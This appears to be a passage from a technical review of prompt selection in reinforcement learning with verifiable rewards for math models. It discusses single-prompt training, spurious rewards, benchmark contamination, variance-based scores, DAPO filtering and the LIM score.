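The difference in score between the answers 12.8 and 12.7 is too small to interpret, because the wind problem with its original answer scored 74.0% in the comparison of fourteen prompts and 74.8% here, under nominally the same conditions. The two answers do equally well even though, at the sampled rates, only about 40% of groups of eight would contain a rewarded rollout at the start with 12.8, while nearly all would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts with 12.7. The model learned to produce either answer within the run, so a slow start did little harm. A rollout that reaches 12.8 has almost always gone through the same correct steps as one that reaches 12.7, so the reward reinforces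 those steps along with the rounding error.

When the prompt is labeled with an answer the model cannot guess, no group of rollouts provides a reward signal, so only the entropy bonus and the penalties affect training. The model then scores 64.4%, close to its score when trained with those terms and no reward. Using the incorrect answer 4 as the label gives a lower score because the model can learn to produce it. A rollout must make a particular mistake to earn the reward, so each update strengthens the faulty calculation and weakens the correct one. The model still ended 21 points above its starting score because it learned to finish its answers.

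The order suggests that whether the reference answer is correct matters less than which reasoning earns the reward. Results from the full pool support this. When Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the reference answers with random wrong ones, the six-benchmark average fell by only 1.3 points. With 90% replaced, the average fell to 31.2%, below the result for the wind problem alone, although about 120 prompts still had correct answers.

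### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) weakened the reward further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems and changed only the rule for assigning rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| A rollout earns the reward if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
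| its answer is correct (training on a single prompt) | 26.0 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that was the most common one | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The 26.0-point gain from single-prompt training is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything from the prompt. Rewarding wrong answers helped in Shao and colleagues' experiments, even though rewarding the answer 4 did damage, possibly because they used the wrong answers that the model gave most often. They suggest that many of these are close to the truth, so rewarding them rewards reasoning that is largely sound.

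The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried single-prompt training on ten models, and it worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. The effect also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

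Random rewards can amplify a habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Before this training, the model wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers to MATH500 and predicted its output without being able to run it. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of answers. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 22.

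Code reasoning also helps explain why a format reward can improve more than format. With that reward, the number of MATH500 answers containing code rose from 325 to 466 out of 500. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing code, the format reward no longer helped this model. Rewards for correct answers still helped under the same restriction, so they must do something besides making code more frequent.

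Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of existing habits under random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each update. Without clipping, random rewards would, on average, push a token's probability up as often as down. With clipping, once a token's probability has risen beyond the upper limit, positive advantages stop pushing it up, but negative ones still push it down. Below the lower limit, the reverse holds. If the upper limit is 20% above the old probability, a token that started at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to reach it, and no probability can exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore avoid the downward correction but still get the upward one, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, and it rose or fell by chance from run to run.

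### Had the models seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that the Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

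The gain from one prompt may be larger on tests that the models may have memorised. The table combines Wu and colleagues' figures for the 7B model with Wang and colleagues' results for the 1.5B model trained on the wind problem. Both models were originally trained on the same corpus.

| Test | Endings reproduced by the 7B model (%) | Format reward (%) | Correctness reward (%) | Difference (points) |
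|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 7.4 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| Undergraduate science and mathematics | 0.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 7.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.3 |

The undergraduate problems show almost no sign of verbatim recall, but the correctness reward adds as much on them as on MATH500, so memorised test problems probably don't explain all of the gain beyond format. The comparison is loose because the two groups tested models of different sizes and partly different AMC problems, and because 3.3 points on the AIME is one problem out of 30.

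In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues avoided old benchmarks by using a program to generate arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these expressions and tested it on 300 others. The answers have many decimal places, so the reward measured closeness to the correct answer instead of an exact match. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers but do not improve its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and hypothesises that such training makes retrieval of stored answers override the model's general reasoning.

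*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also discusses contamination and lists single-prompt training among the spurious reward signals, next to random rewards and wrong answers. This classification goes too far because single-prompt training uses a real correctness check. The check matters, since results fell when Wang and colleagues replaced it with a format reward or a misleading answer in their controls.

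### Replies and newer tests

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. They derive an upper bound on the bias from clipping and find it too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping makes the model's output less varied, but less variety alone does not make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they take as evidence against contamination. In their account, the gain depends on how strong the model already is. A random reward does harm when it is given to a wrong answer, and a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers.

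Because QwQ is a Qwen model, the evidence from Chen and colleagues rests mainly on their Llama results, which conflict with what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also test mainly on MATH500. They cite an objection by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not consistently improve reasoning and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. Shao and colleagues have also become more cautious. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability.

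*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested random rewards on clean, newly generated arithmetic problems. It used versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. Random rewards did little for versions from the first and longest stage, which uses mostly web text. With versions from the next stage, which uses selected and more task-focused data, some runs with random rewards improved enormously.

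To test whether this depends on the answers or on the model, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of the web-text stage and started at 2.5% accuracy. The later one came from shortly afterwards and started at 13.5%. Over 16 runs on rollouts written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On rollouts written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference, because both versions received the same accidentally rewarded mistakes.

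The best single run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that run's group was 4.5 points. The averages fit Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards bring no reliable improvement on clean problems. The disagreement between the two studies is more about which runs matter than about the data. Mao and colleagues show that a large gain is possible without memorised test problems, though the later version may have been trained on similar arithmetic in its task-focused stage.

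In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real arithmetic problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. So a prompt can contribute something just by including an instruction to solve a maths problem, even if there is no problem to solve.

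*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, says it is still unclear whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

These disputes reflect a more general one over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already has. The single-prompt results led Wang and colleagues to the second view, which Shao and colleagues also favour, at least for the amounts of training common in open research. Both cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that counted how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, models trained with RLVR gradually fall behind their base models as k grows.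 This would mean that training makes good solutions more frequent without making new problems solvable. Pang and colleagues' results with 64 attempts per problem fit this view.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test supports the opposite view. After training with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of its 16 attempts before this training, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Shao and colleagues also found that, with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, as it did with random ones, but later wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. They read this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

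Whether a model seems to have an ability already depends on how many attempts the test allows. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 63% chance in a thousand. The same improvement can therefore look like a new ability with 16 attempts but an old one with a thousand. This makes beating the best of 16 attempts weaker evidence of a new ability than it sounds. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the improvement as a transfer of accurate one-step arithmetic to longer calculations, and whether combining old skills in this way counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

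RLVR can reinforce only what the model has written, but that doesn't settle the question either. Each update changes what the model is likely to write next, and after many updates it may produce solutions that were practically out of reach at the start. Mao and colleagues avoid the dichotomy by asking how far a model can get from its current state with a given kind and amount of training, which they call reachability. Models with equal scores can differ widely in reachability. Two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

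The two views have different implications for a prompt's value. If training brings out an existing ability, many prompts can have the same effect, and removing any one of them from a large set will make almost no difference. The size of the gain then depends mainly on the model, and a prompt that greatly improves Qwen2.5-Math may be nearly useless for Llama. If training adds abilities, prompts that exercise different skills cannot replace each other. A prompt is most valuable when the model lacks the skill it requires but sometimes succeeds anyway, and a training set has to cover every skill the model should acquire.

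The single-prompt results mostly fit the first view. Prompts from unrelated topics produce similar gains, and the gains overlap, because training on the wind and circle problems together achieves hardly more than training on either alone. The best evidence for the second view comes from a run on 700 arithmetic expressions. To test whether one prompt can also add an ability, one could repeat that run with a single expression and compare the result with many attempts by the untrained model.

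## How do scores based on reward variance work?

Many methods score a prompt by how much its rewards vary, because GRPO has nothing to compare when the rewards are all the same. The two prompts that helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B least, for example, were the ones it almost never solved. These scores take little extra compute because they use only the rewards the checker already assigns during training. But "variance" has two meanings in this literature, and a prompt can have the highest possible variance in one sense and none in the other.

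### Variance within a group and variance over time

Within-group variance measures how much rewards differ across the rollouts for one prompt at one point in training. For right-or-wrong rewards, it equals p(1−p), where p is the solve rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the model solves the prompt half the time.

Wang and colleagues calculate historical variance by recording a prompt's solve rate in every epoch (pass through the training set) and taking the variance of these rates over the whole training run. The table compares the two quantities for invented prompts.

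| Solve rates in four epochs | Average within-group variance | Historical variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the historical variance and the average within-group variance add up to m(1−m), where m is the prompt's average solve rate. So among prompts with the same average solve rate, those with a higher historical variance have a lower average within-group variance.

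The prompt with solve rates of 0, 0, 1 and 1 produced only zero-signal groups, so its own rewards never trained the model. The model must have learned to solve it through training on other prompts. A high historical variance therefore shows that training changed the model's success on the prompt, but not that training on that prompt caused the change. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the solve rates, so a prompt that the model learns and one that it forgets can have the same historical variance.

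Wang and colleagues justify their score by citing earlier work that found reward variance to be critical for reinforcement learning. The argument in the next two parts of this section supports that claim for within-group variance but not for historical variance, which needs separate evidence.

Both quantities are also noisy. With eight rollouts per epoch, a prompt with a constant solve rate of 0.5 will have measured solve rates that vary around 0.5, so its historical variance will be about 0.03 instead of zero. Wang and colleagues' 500-step run passed through the 1,209 prompts about 53 times, which makes the score more stable but does not remove this upward bias.

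### Why mixed results push the model harder

Bay and Yearick's formula gives a prompt's update as the standard deviation of its rewards times the contrast between its correct and wrong rollouts. It can be derived in four steps. Let g₊ be the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and g₋ the same for the wrong ones.

1. A correct rollout has a reward of 1, which is 1−p above the mean. Correct rollouts make up a share p of the total, so together they contribute p(1−p)g₊.
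2. A wrong rollout has a reward of 0, which is p below the mean. Wrong rollouts make up a share 1−p, so together they contribute −p(1−p)g₋.
3. The sum is p(1−p)(g₊ − g₋).
4. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), which leaves √(p(1−p))(g₊ − g₋).

The factor in front of the contrast depends only on the solve rate p. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, or 0.5 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the reward. At p = 0.1 it is 0.09, or 0.3 with the division. If the contrasts are equally long, a prompt that the model solves one time in ten therefore produces a gradient 36% as large as one it solves half the time, or 60% as large under GRPO.

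This calculation treats p as known, but a real trainer estimates it from a small group of responses, which may be all correct or all incorrect and so give no signal. The probability that a group of eight gives a signal is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. The last column of the table shows the average factor that GRPO applies, counting groups without a signal as zero.

| Solve rate | p(1−p) | √(p(1−p)) | Chance of a signal in a group of eight | Average GRPO factor in groups of eight |
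|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 90% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 34% | 0.12 |

With groups of eight, a prompt at p = 0.1 therefore has only 45% of the push of a prompt at p = 0.5, rather than the 60% given by the square-root formula. At p = 0.05, the share drops to a quarter. Larger groups bring GRPO closer to that formula.

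The derivation explains why so many methods favor prompts of medium difficulty, but it only covers the size of the factor. Two prompts with a solve rate of 0.5 may change the model in quite different directions, and only one of them may improve its test performance.

### A limit on the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that when reward variance is low, later updates do not quickly grow to make up for a small first one. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its theorem allows any reward between −1 and 1, so it also covers a checker's scores.

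By the theorem, training needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where V is the starting model's within-group reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The proof builds on an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues add that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which limits how fast the gradient can grow. A model with low variance therefore starts on a plateau in the reward and leaves it slowly.

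The cube root makes this a mild limit for most prompts. If every prompt's solve rate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the minimum time would be about 40% longer. With solve rates of 0.001, it would be more than six times as long. The theorem therefore matters mainly for training sets that consist almost entirely of prompts the model almost never solves or almost always solves. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high.

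Razin and colleagues assume exact gradients and extremely small steps, and they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their experiments used ordinary sampled gradients on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and rewards with a higher variance still tended to rise faster.

They also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model less effectively than an inaccurate one if it gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the language model is likely to write. Likewise, a prompt with a correct reference answer is not useful if the language model always or never reaches that answer. They also prove that the same reward model can give high reward variance for one language model and low variance for another. A ranking of prompts by variance is therefore specific to the language model used to compute it.

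### Discarding groups without a signal

The simplest use of within-group variance is the filter in *DAPO*, which discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward, since they provide no training signal. The trainer generates sixteen rollouts per prompt, keeps the groups with mixed rewards, and updates the model only once it has a full batch of 512 such groups. The filter becomes more necessary as training continues, because the model solves more of the prompts in all sixteen rollouts.

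DAPO tested the filter on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model than most in this field, with about 17,000 mathematics problems. It added several changes to GRPO one at a time, with the filter last. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30% with plain GRPO, 42% with every change except the filter, and 50% with the filter added. The filter's 8 points were the largest gain from any single change. But the test has only 30 problems, each setting has one reported result, and adding the changes in a different order might have divided the 20-point total gain differently.

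Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, independently tested the complete DAPO recipe on three sizes of Qwen3 models. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, DAPO scored 3.0 points below GRPO on the 1.7B model, matched it on the 4B model, and scored 2.1 points above it on the 8B model. The filter is one part of the recipe, so these results do not isolate its effect, but they make a general gain of eight points look unlikely.

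*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the filter hindered improvement after about 75 steps. However, the paper describes the filter as sometimes removing all the correct responses to a prompt and leaving the inferior ones. DAPO removes only whole groups of responses, so the experiment may have tested a different procedure.

The filter also uses extra computation, because the model has to write the rollouts before the trainer can discard them. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports that filtering generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch. The team saved surplus mixed groups that did not fit into one batch for the next. The DAPO team argue that the extra rollouts need not take much extra time, since a training step usually has to wait for its longest responses. The total number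 of rollouts matters more than the time to someone who pays for each one.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO's filter restricts training to a narrow band of medium difficulty, because hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group. The batches are restricted in this way, but plain GRPO has the same bias because it also learns nothing from an unmixed group. GRPO leaves that group's place in the batch unused, while DAPO fills it with another group, so for a given model, hard and easy prompts keep the same relative influence as under GRPO.

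A trainer has to treat hard prompts differently to give them more influence. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of rollouts from prompt to prompt. This can take a lot of compute, since a prompt with a solve rate of 5% needs 45 rollouts for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead keeps DAPO's fixed group size and increases the advantage of the rare correct responses.

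### Predicting which prompts to skip

A trainer could avoid the wasted rollouts by predicting which groups would provide no training signal. GRESO, a method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, tries to do this. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the trainer records each prompt's successes and failures and uses this record to identify prompts that are unlikely to contribute to an update. According to *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), GRESO removes these prompts before the model generates any rollouts for them. The prediction takes almost no extra compute because it uses rewards from earlier epochs of the same run.

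One unmixed group is weak evidence about a hard prompt. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, two groups of eight in a row will contain no correct answer 44% of the time. A rule that dropped prompts after two such groups would lose almost half of the prompts at this level, including some that the model was about to learn. Solved prompts are safer to skip, since a model that keeps improving will usually go on solving them. Any method that skips prompts has to retest them now and then, because the old results came from an earlier version of the model.

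*Prompt replay* (2026) applies the same intuition by storing prompts with a strong signal and later training on them again along with fresh ones. It stores only the prompts, and the current model writes new responses each time. This avoids training on text from an outdated version of the model, but a stored prompt may have become too easy by the time it is reused.

### Learning what to select

DAPO and GRESO rely on a rule that a person has chosen. Lu and colleagues instead train a small neural network, the scheduler, to predict which data will help. It selects individual rollouts and not prompts, and works in four steps:

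1. The trainer describes each rollout with ten numbers. They include its reward and advantage, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, its length, how random its wording is, how often the trainer has used it, and how many rounds ago the model wrote it.
2. The scheduler predicts from these numbers how useful the rollout will be.
3. The trainer updates the language model on the rollouts with the highest predictions. It takes either the best ones from each new group or the best ones from a store of recent rounds. Some of the time it picks the newest rollouts regardless of their predictions, so that the scheduler does not only learn about its own favourites.
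4. The trainer compares the average reward of the next batch with that of the current one, with a penalty if the model's output becomes too random. It credits the change to the selected rollouts in proportion to the size of their advantages and corrects the scheduler accordingly.

The standard deviation of the group's rewards is one of the scheduler's ten inputs, so the scheduler can learn to favour mixed groups if this helps. It can also learn to give the same standard deviation less weight when the trainer has already used the rollout several times.

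Lu and colleagues tested both ways of selecting rollouts with three algorithms on the three Qwen3 models. The six-benchmark average improved in sixteen of the eighteen comparisons. The relative changes ranged from −1.7% to +15.7%, with a median of about 3.5%. Both gains of 15.7% came from adding the scheduler to DAPO on the 1.7B model. DAPO alone had done worse than GRPO on that model, and with the scheduler it only reached about the same level as GRPO with the scheduler. Selecting rollouts at random lowered performance on the 4B model, so the benefit does not come merely from training on fewer rollouts.

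Choosing the best rollouts within each group halved the time spent on updates. It does not reduce the time spent generating rollouts, because the scheduler can only choose among responses that already exist. GRESO, by contrast, reduces the number of rollouts generated.

The feedback in the last step is crude. Consecutive batches contain different prompts, so an easier batch looks like progress. Lu and colleagues reduce this noise with a moving average. A more fundamental problem is that the trainer doesn't measure which of the selected rollouts caused the change. It gives more credit to those with large advantages, on the assumption that they contributed more, so what the scheduler learns reflects this assumption as well as the rewards.

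### How well does historical variance predict the gain?

Wang and colleagues' experiments test the historical variance score on the data for which they designed it. The most favourable result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks after training on the sixteen highest-scoring prompts, compared with 40.2% after training on sixteen drawn at random from the pool. The ranking came from the 1.5B model, so it seems to have carried over to a larger model in the same family.

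The 2.3-point advantage varies across benchmarks. The top sixteen prompts led by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 but trailed by 3.3 points on AIME 2025. They led by an average of 2.2 points on the other four benchmarks, so the result does not depend on the AIME alone. But Wang and colleagues drew only one random set and report one result for each set. Another sixteen random prompts might have done better.

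Two of their other results on the same model make the score look less important. The model also reached 40.2% when trained on the wind problem alone, the same as with the sixteen random prompts. It reached 42.5% when trained on four prompts, the same as with the top sixteen, even though one of the four was ranked last.

The single-prompt runs on the 1.5B model test the ranking more directly. Training on the prompts ranked 4th, 7th and 11th raised MATH500 accuracy to between 64.0% and 65.6%, while training on those ranked 1,201st and 1,209th raised it to 71.4% and 72.2%. Across all fourteen prompts, the rank correlation between historical variance and the final score is about 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. It falls to about −0.1 without the two prompts that almost never earned a reward. Fourteen prompts are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but there is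 no sign of a strong one.

The score correctly ranked those two failures near the bottom, but it could not separate them from useful prompts, because a solve rate that stays near 0 and one that stays near 1 both have almost no historical variance. Pang and colleagues describe the prompt ranked 1,209th as one that Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually solves but sometimes gets wrong. Such a prompt can evidently work well for single-prompt training, even though its solve rate hardly changes during ordinary training.

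Combining the top sixteen prompts did not help the 1.5B model either. It reached 71.6% on MATH500, compared with 74.0% using the first prompt alone. Wang and colleagues write that their criterion is not necessarily the best, and that single-prompt training may work largely regardless of how one selects the prompt.

### Pairing a hard prompt with an easy one

*Beyond Variance*, by Pang and colleagues, instead argues that the most informative events are rare successes on hard prompts, which show the model what to do, and rare failures on easy prompts, which show it what to avoid. It therefore proposes including one hard prompt and one easy prompt in each update.

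To find these prompts, they have the untrained model attempt many candidates in groups of eight. The hard candidates come from AIME 2025 and the easy ones from Wang and colleagues' pool. They drop candidates with solve rates below 1/8 or above 7/8, then pick the hard prompt closest to 1/8 and the easy prompt closest to 7/8. Their main pair is an AIME problem about the area of a region in a plane and the calculus problem from the bottom of the historical ranking. They exclude this AIME problem from the test.

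Pairing a prompt that has a solve rate of 1/8 with one that has a solve rate of 7/8 is an odd choice if prompts are judged by within-group variance. At either rate, p(1−p) is only 0.11, less than half its maximum, and about a third of the groups give no signal because all their rollouts get the same reward. In the remaining groups, the rare rollout has a large advantage, but the group as a whole still produces a smaller update than an evenly split one. So if the pairing works, it must be because the two prompts improve the direction of the update rather than its size.

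The solve rates also apply only to the start of training, but Pang and colleagues choose the pair once and keep it throughout. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model initially solved one problem 22% of the time, and within 100 steps it solved it almost every time. A model may therefore soon stop failing on a prompt that starts with a solve rate of 7/8.

The table shows single-attempt accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Weighted" refers to Pang and colleagues' version of GRPO, which gives wrong answers a reward of −100.

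| Training prompts | Algorithm | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.9 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Two with the highest historical variance | GRPO | 3.6 | 46.7 | 67.5 |
| Main pair | GRPO | 2.9 | 47.6 | 58.3 |
| Main pair | Weighted | 5.1 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Pair B | Weighted | 10.7 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Pair C | Weighted | 10.2 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
| Pair D | Weighted | 7.9 | 57.4 | 72.6 |
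| Whole pool | GRPO | 10.4 | 61.5 | 76.2 |

Pang and colleagues emphasise the results with several attempts per problem. With eight attempts, the model trained on the main pair solved 22.2% of AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for the model trained on the high-variance pair. The untrained model already solved 21.5%, so most of this difference comes from the drop in score after training on the high-variance pair. Training on the main pair raised the score by only 0.7 percentage points.

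With one attempt, the main pair is not clearly better than the high-variance pair. It leads slightly on the AMC and the AIME but trails by 1.9 points on MATH500. When both pairs use plain GRPO, the main pair trails by 9.2 points on MATH500.

The effect of the weighting is hard to explain. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the −100, just as it cancels a reward of −1. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a tiny constant that the software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. For a group with one correct rollout in eight, this constant changes the advantages by less than two parts in a million, which can hardly produce a gain of seven points on MATH500. The gain could also come from an unnoticed difference between the two implementations, or from chance, although three different pairs of high-variance prompts scored within a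 point of each other on all three tests.

The additional pairs give stronger support. Pairs B and C almost match the whole pool on all three tests, and they beat the high-variance pair by about 14 points on the AMC. The weighting is unlikely to explain this lead, since it changed the main pair's AMC score by only 0.4 points. The AIME results are less certain because the hard prompts come from that test, and Pang and colleagues mention removing the training problem only for the main pair. A training problem left in the test could raise a score by up to 3.3 points.

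These runs also change the likely explanation for the high-variance pair's poor performance relative to the pool. Training on pairs B and C used the same number of steps and rollouts, so the small budget alone cannot explain the high-variance pair's result. The choice of prompts probably mattered more than Wang and colleagues' results on the smaller model suggested.

It is less clear that the solve rates made the difference. All four pairs were chosen by the same method, but their results range from 65.6% to 75.5% on MATH500 and from 48.0% to 61.2% on the AMC. The easy prompt in pair D is the circle problem, which is also one of the top prompts by historical variance, so the two criteria can select the same prompt. Pang and colleagues did not train on random pairs, so we don't know how often two arbitrary prompts would do as well as pairs B and C. The spread among their pairs suggests that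 much of a prompt's effect depends on what the model writes in its correct and wrong solutions, which a solve rate does not measure.

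## How do learning-impact scores and scores from the model's internal states work?

The historical variance score uses a prompt's solve rates from an earlier run but ignores their order. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) compare how a prompt's rewards change over the whole run with how rewards change across the training set. They call this score Learning Impact Measurement (LIM) and assume that the most valuable prompts are those on which the model progresses as it does overall. Several scores from 2026 need no earlier run. They are computed from the untrained model's internal activity while it reads or solves a problem, or from the probabilities it gives to its own words.

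### The LIM formula

Let rₖ be a prompt's average reward in epoch k, and aₖ the average reward of all prompts in that epoch. The score is

LIM = 1 − Σ(rₖ − aₖ)² / Σ(1 − aₖ)²

The numerator sums the squared distances between the prompt's curve and the average curve. The denominator does the same for a prompt that earns the full reward of 1 in every epoch. A prompt that matches the average exactly therefore scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0.

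Suppose the average rewards in three epochs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The denominator is 0.7² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.90. For a prompt with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the numerator is 0.3² + 0² + 0.4² = 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25/0.90 = 0.72. The table compares this prompt with five others.

| Rewards in three epochs | LIM score | Historical variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.94 | 0 |
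| 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues keep every prompt that scores above 0.6, here the first four. The model goes from never solving the fourth prompt to always solving it, yet that prompt scores lower than the second, on which the model makes no progress, and the third, on which it gradually gets worse. The fourth prompt scores far higher on historical variance. Both scores use reward histories, but they can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

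In the actual experiment, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. If every wrong answer is well formatted, the scores in the table stay the same, because every distance in the numerator and denominator grows by a factor of 1.5. Format errors do change the scores. With the same average curve, a prompt the model never solves would score −1.19 instead of 0.22 if all its answers were badly formatted.

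The threshold's effect also depends on how hard the training set is. If the average solve rate stayed at 0.3 throughout training, a prompt that the model never solved would score 0.82 and pass, even though it would produce only zero-signal groups. This is unlikely on MATH, where the model soon solves most problems, but it could happen on a much harder set.

### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty. They computed the scores and trained the original model again on the 1,389 problems that passed. For comparison, they also trained it on a random set of the same size and on a set chosen by a steady-progress rule, which selects problems that show consistent improvement from epoch to epoch.

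| Training data | Prompts | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Random set | 1,389 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Steady progress | 1,138 | 28.3 | 74.6 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| LIM set | 1,389 | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| All prompts | 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |

The LIM set did as well as the full set with a sixth of the prompts. Its 1.1-point lead over the full set is too small to count as an improvement, since it comes from seven more correct answers on MATH500 and three more among 160 attempts on the AMC. Its 8.7-point lead over the random set is much larger, but there was only one random set, and the results give only one figure per setting.

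The steady-progress rule recovered most of that lead with fewer prompts. Li and colleagues say it fell short because it misses prompts on which the model improves quickly and then levels off. The 3.2-point gap on these tests is weak evidence for that explanation, but the result suggests that the exact formula matters less than avoiding the prompts that both rules exclude.

### Does the score measure impact?

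LIM estimates a prompt's impact from how closely its curve resembles the average curve. Li and colleagues did not remove prompts one at a time to see what changed, so their experiment tests the selected set as a whole, not the value of any individual prompt. As with historical variance, a prompt's curve may also reflect training on the other prompts.

The good results could also have a simpler explanation. Prompts that the model never or always solves tend to lie far from the average, so the threshold removes many prompts that give no signal, while the random set keeps them. The comparison does not include a set of 1,389 prompts chosen only for their intermediate solve rates, which would show whether choosing prompts that follow the curve adds anything.

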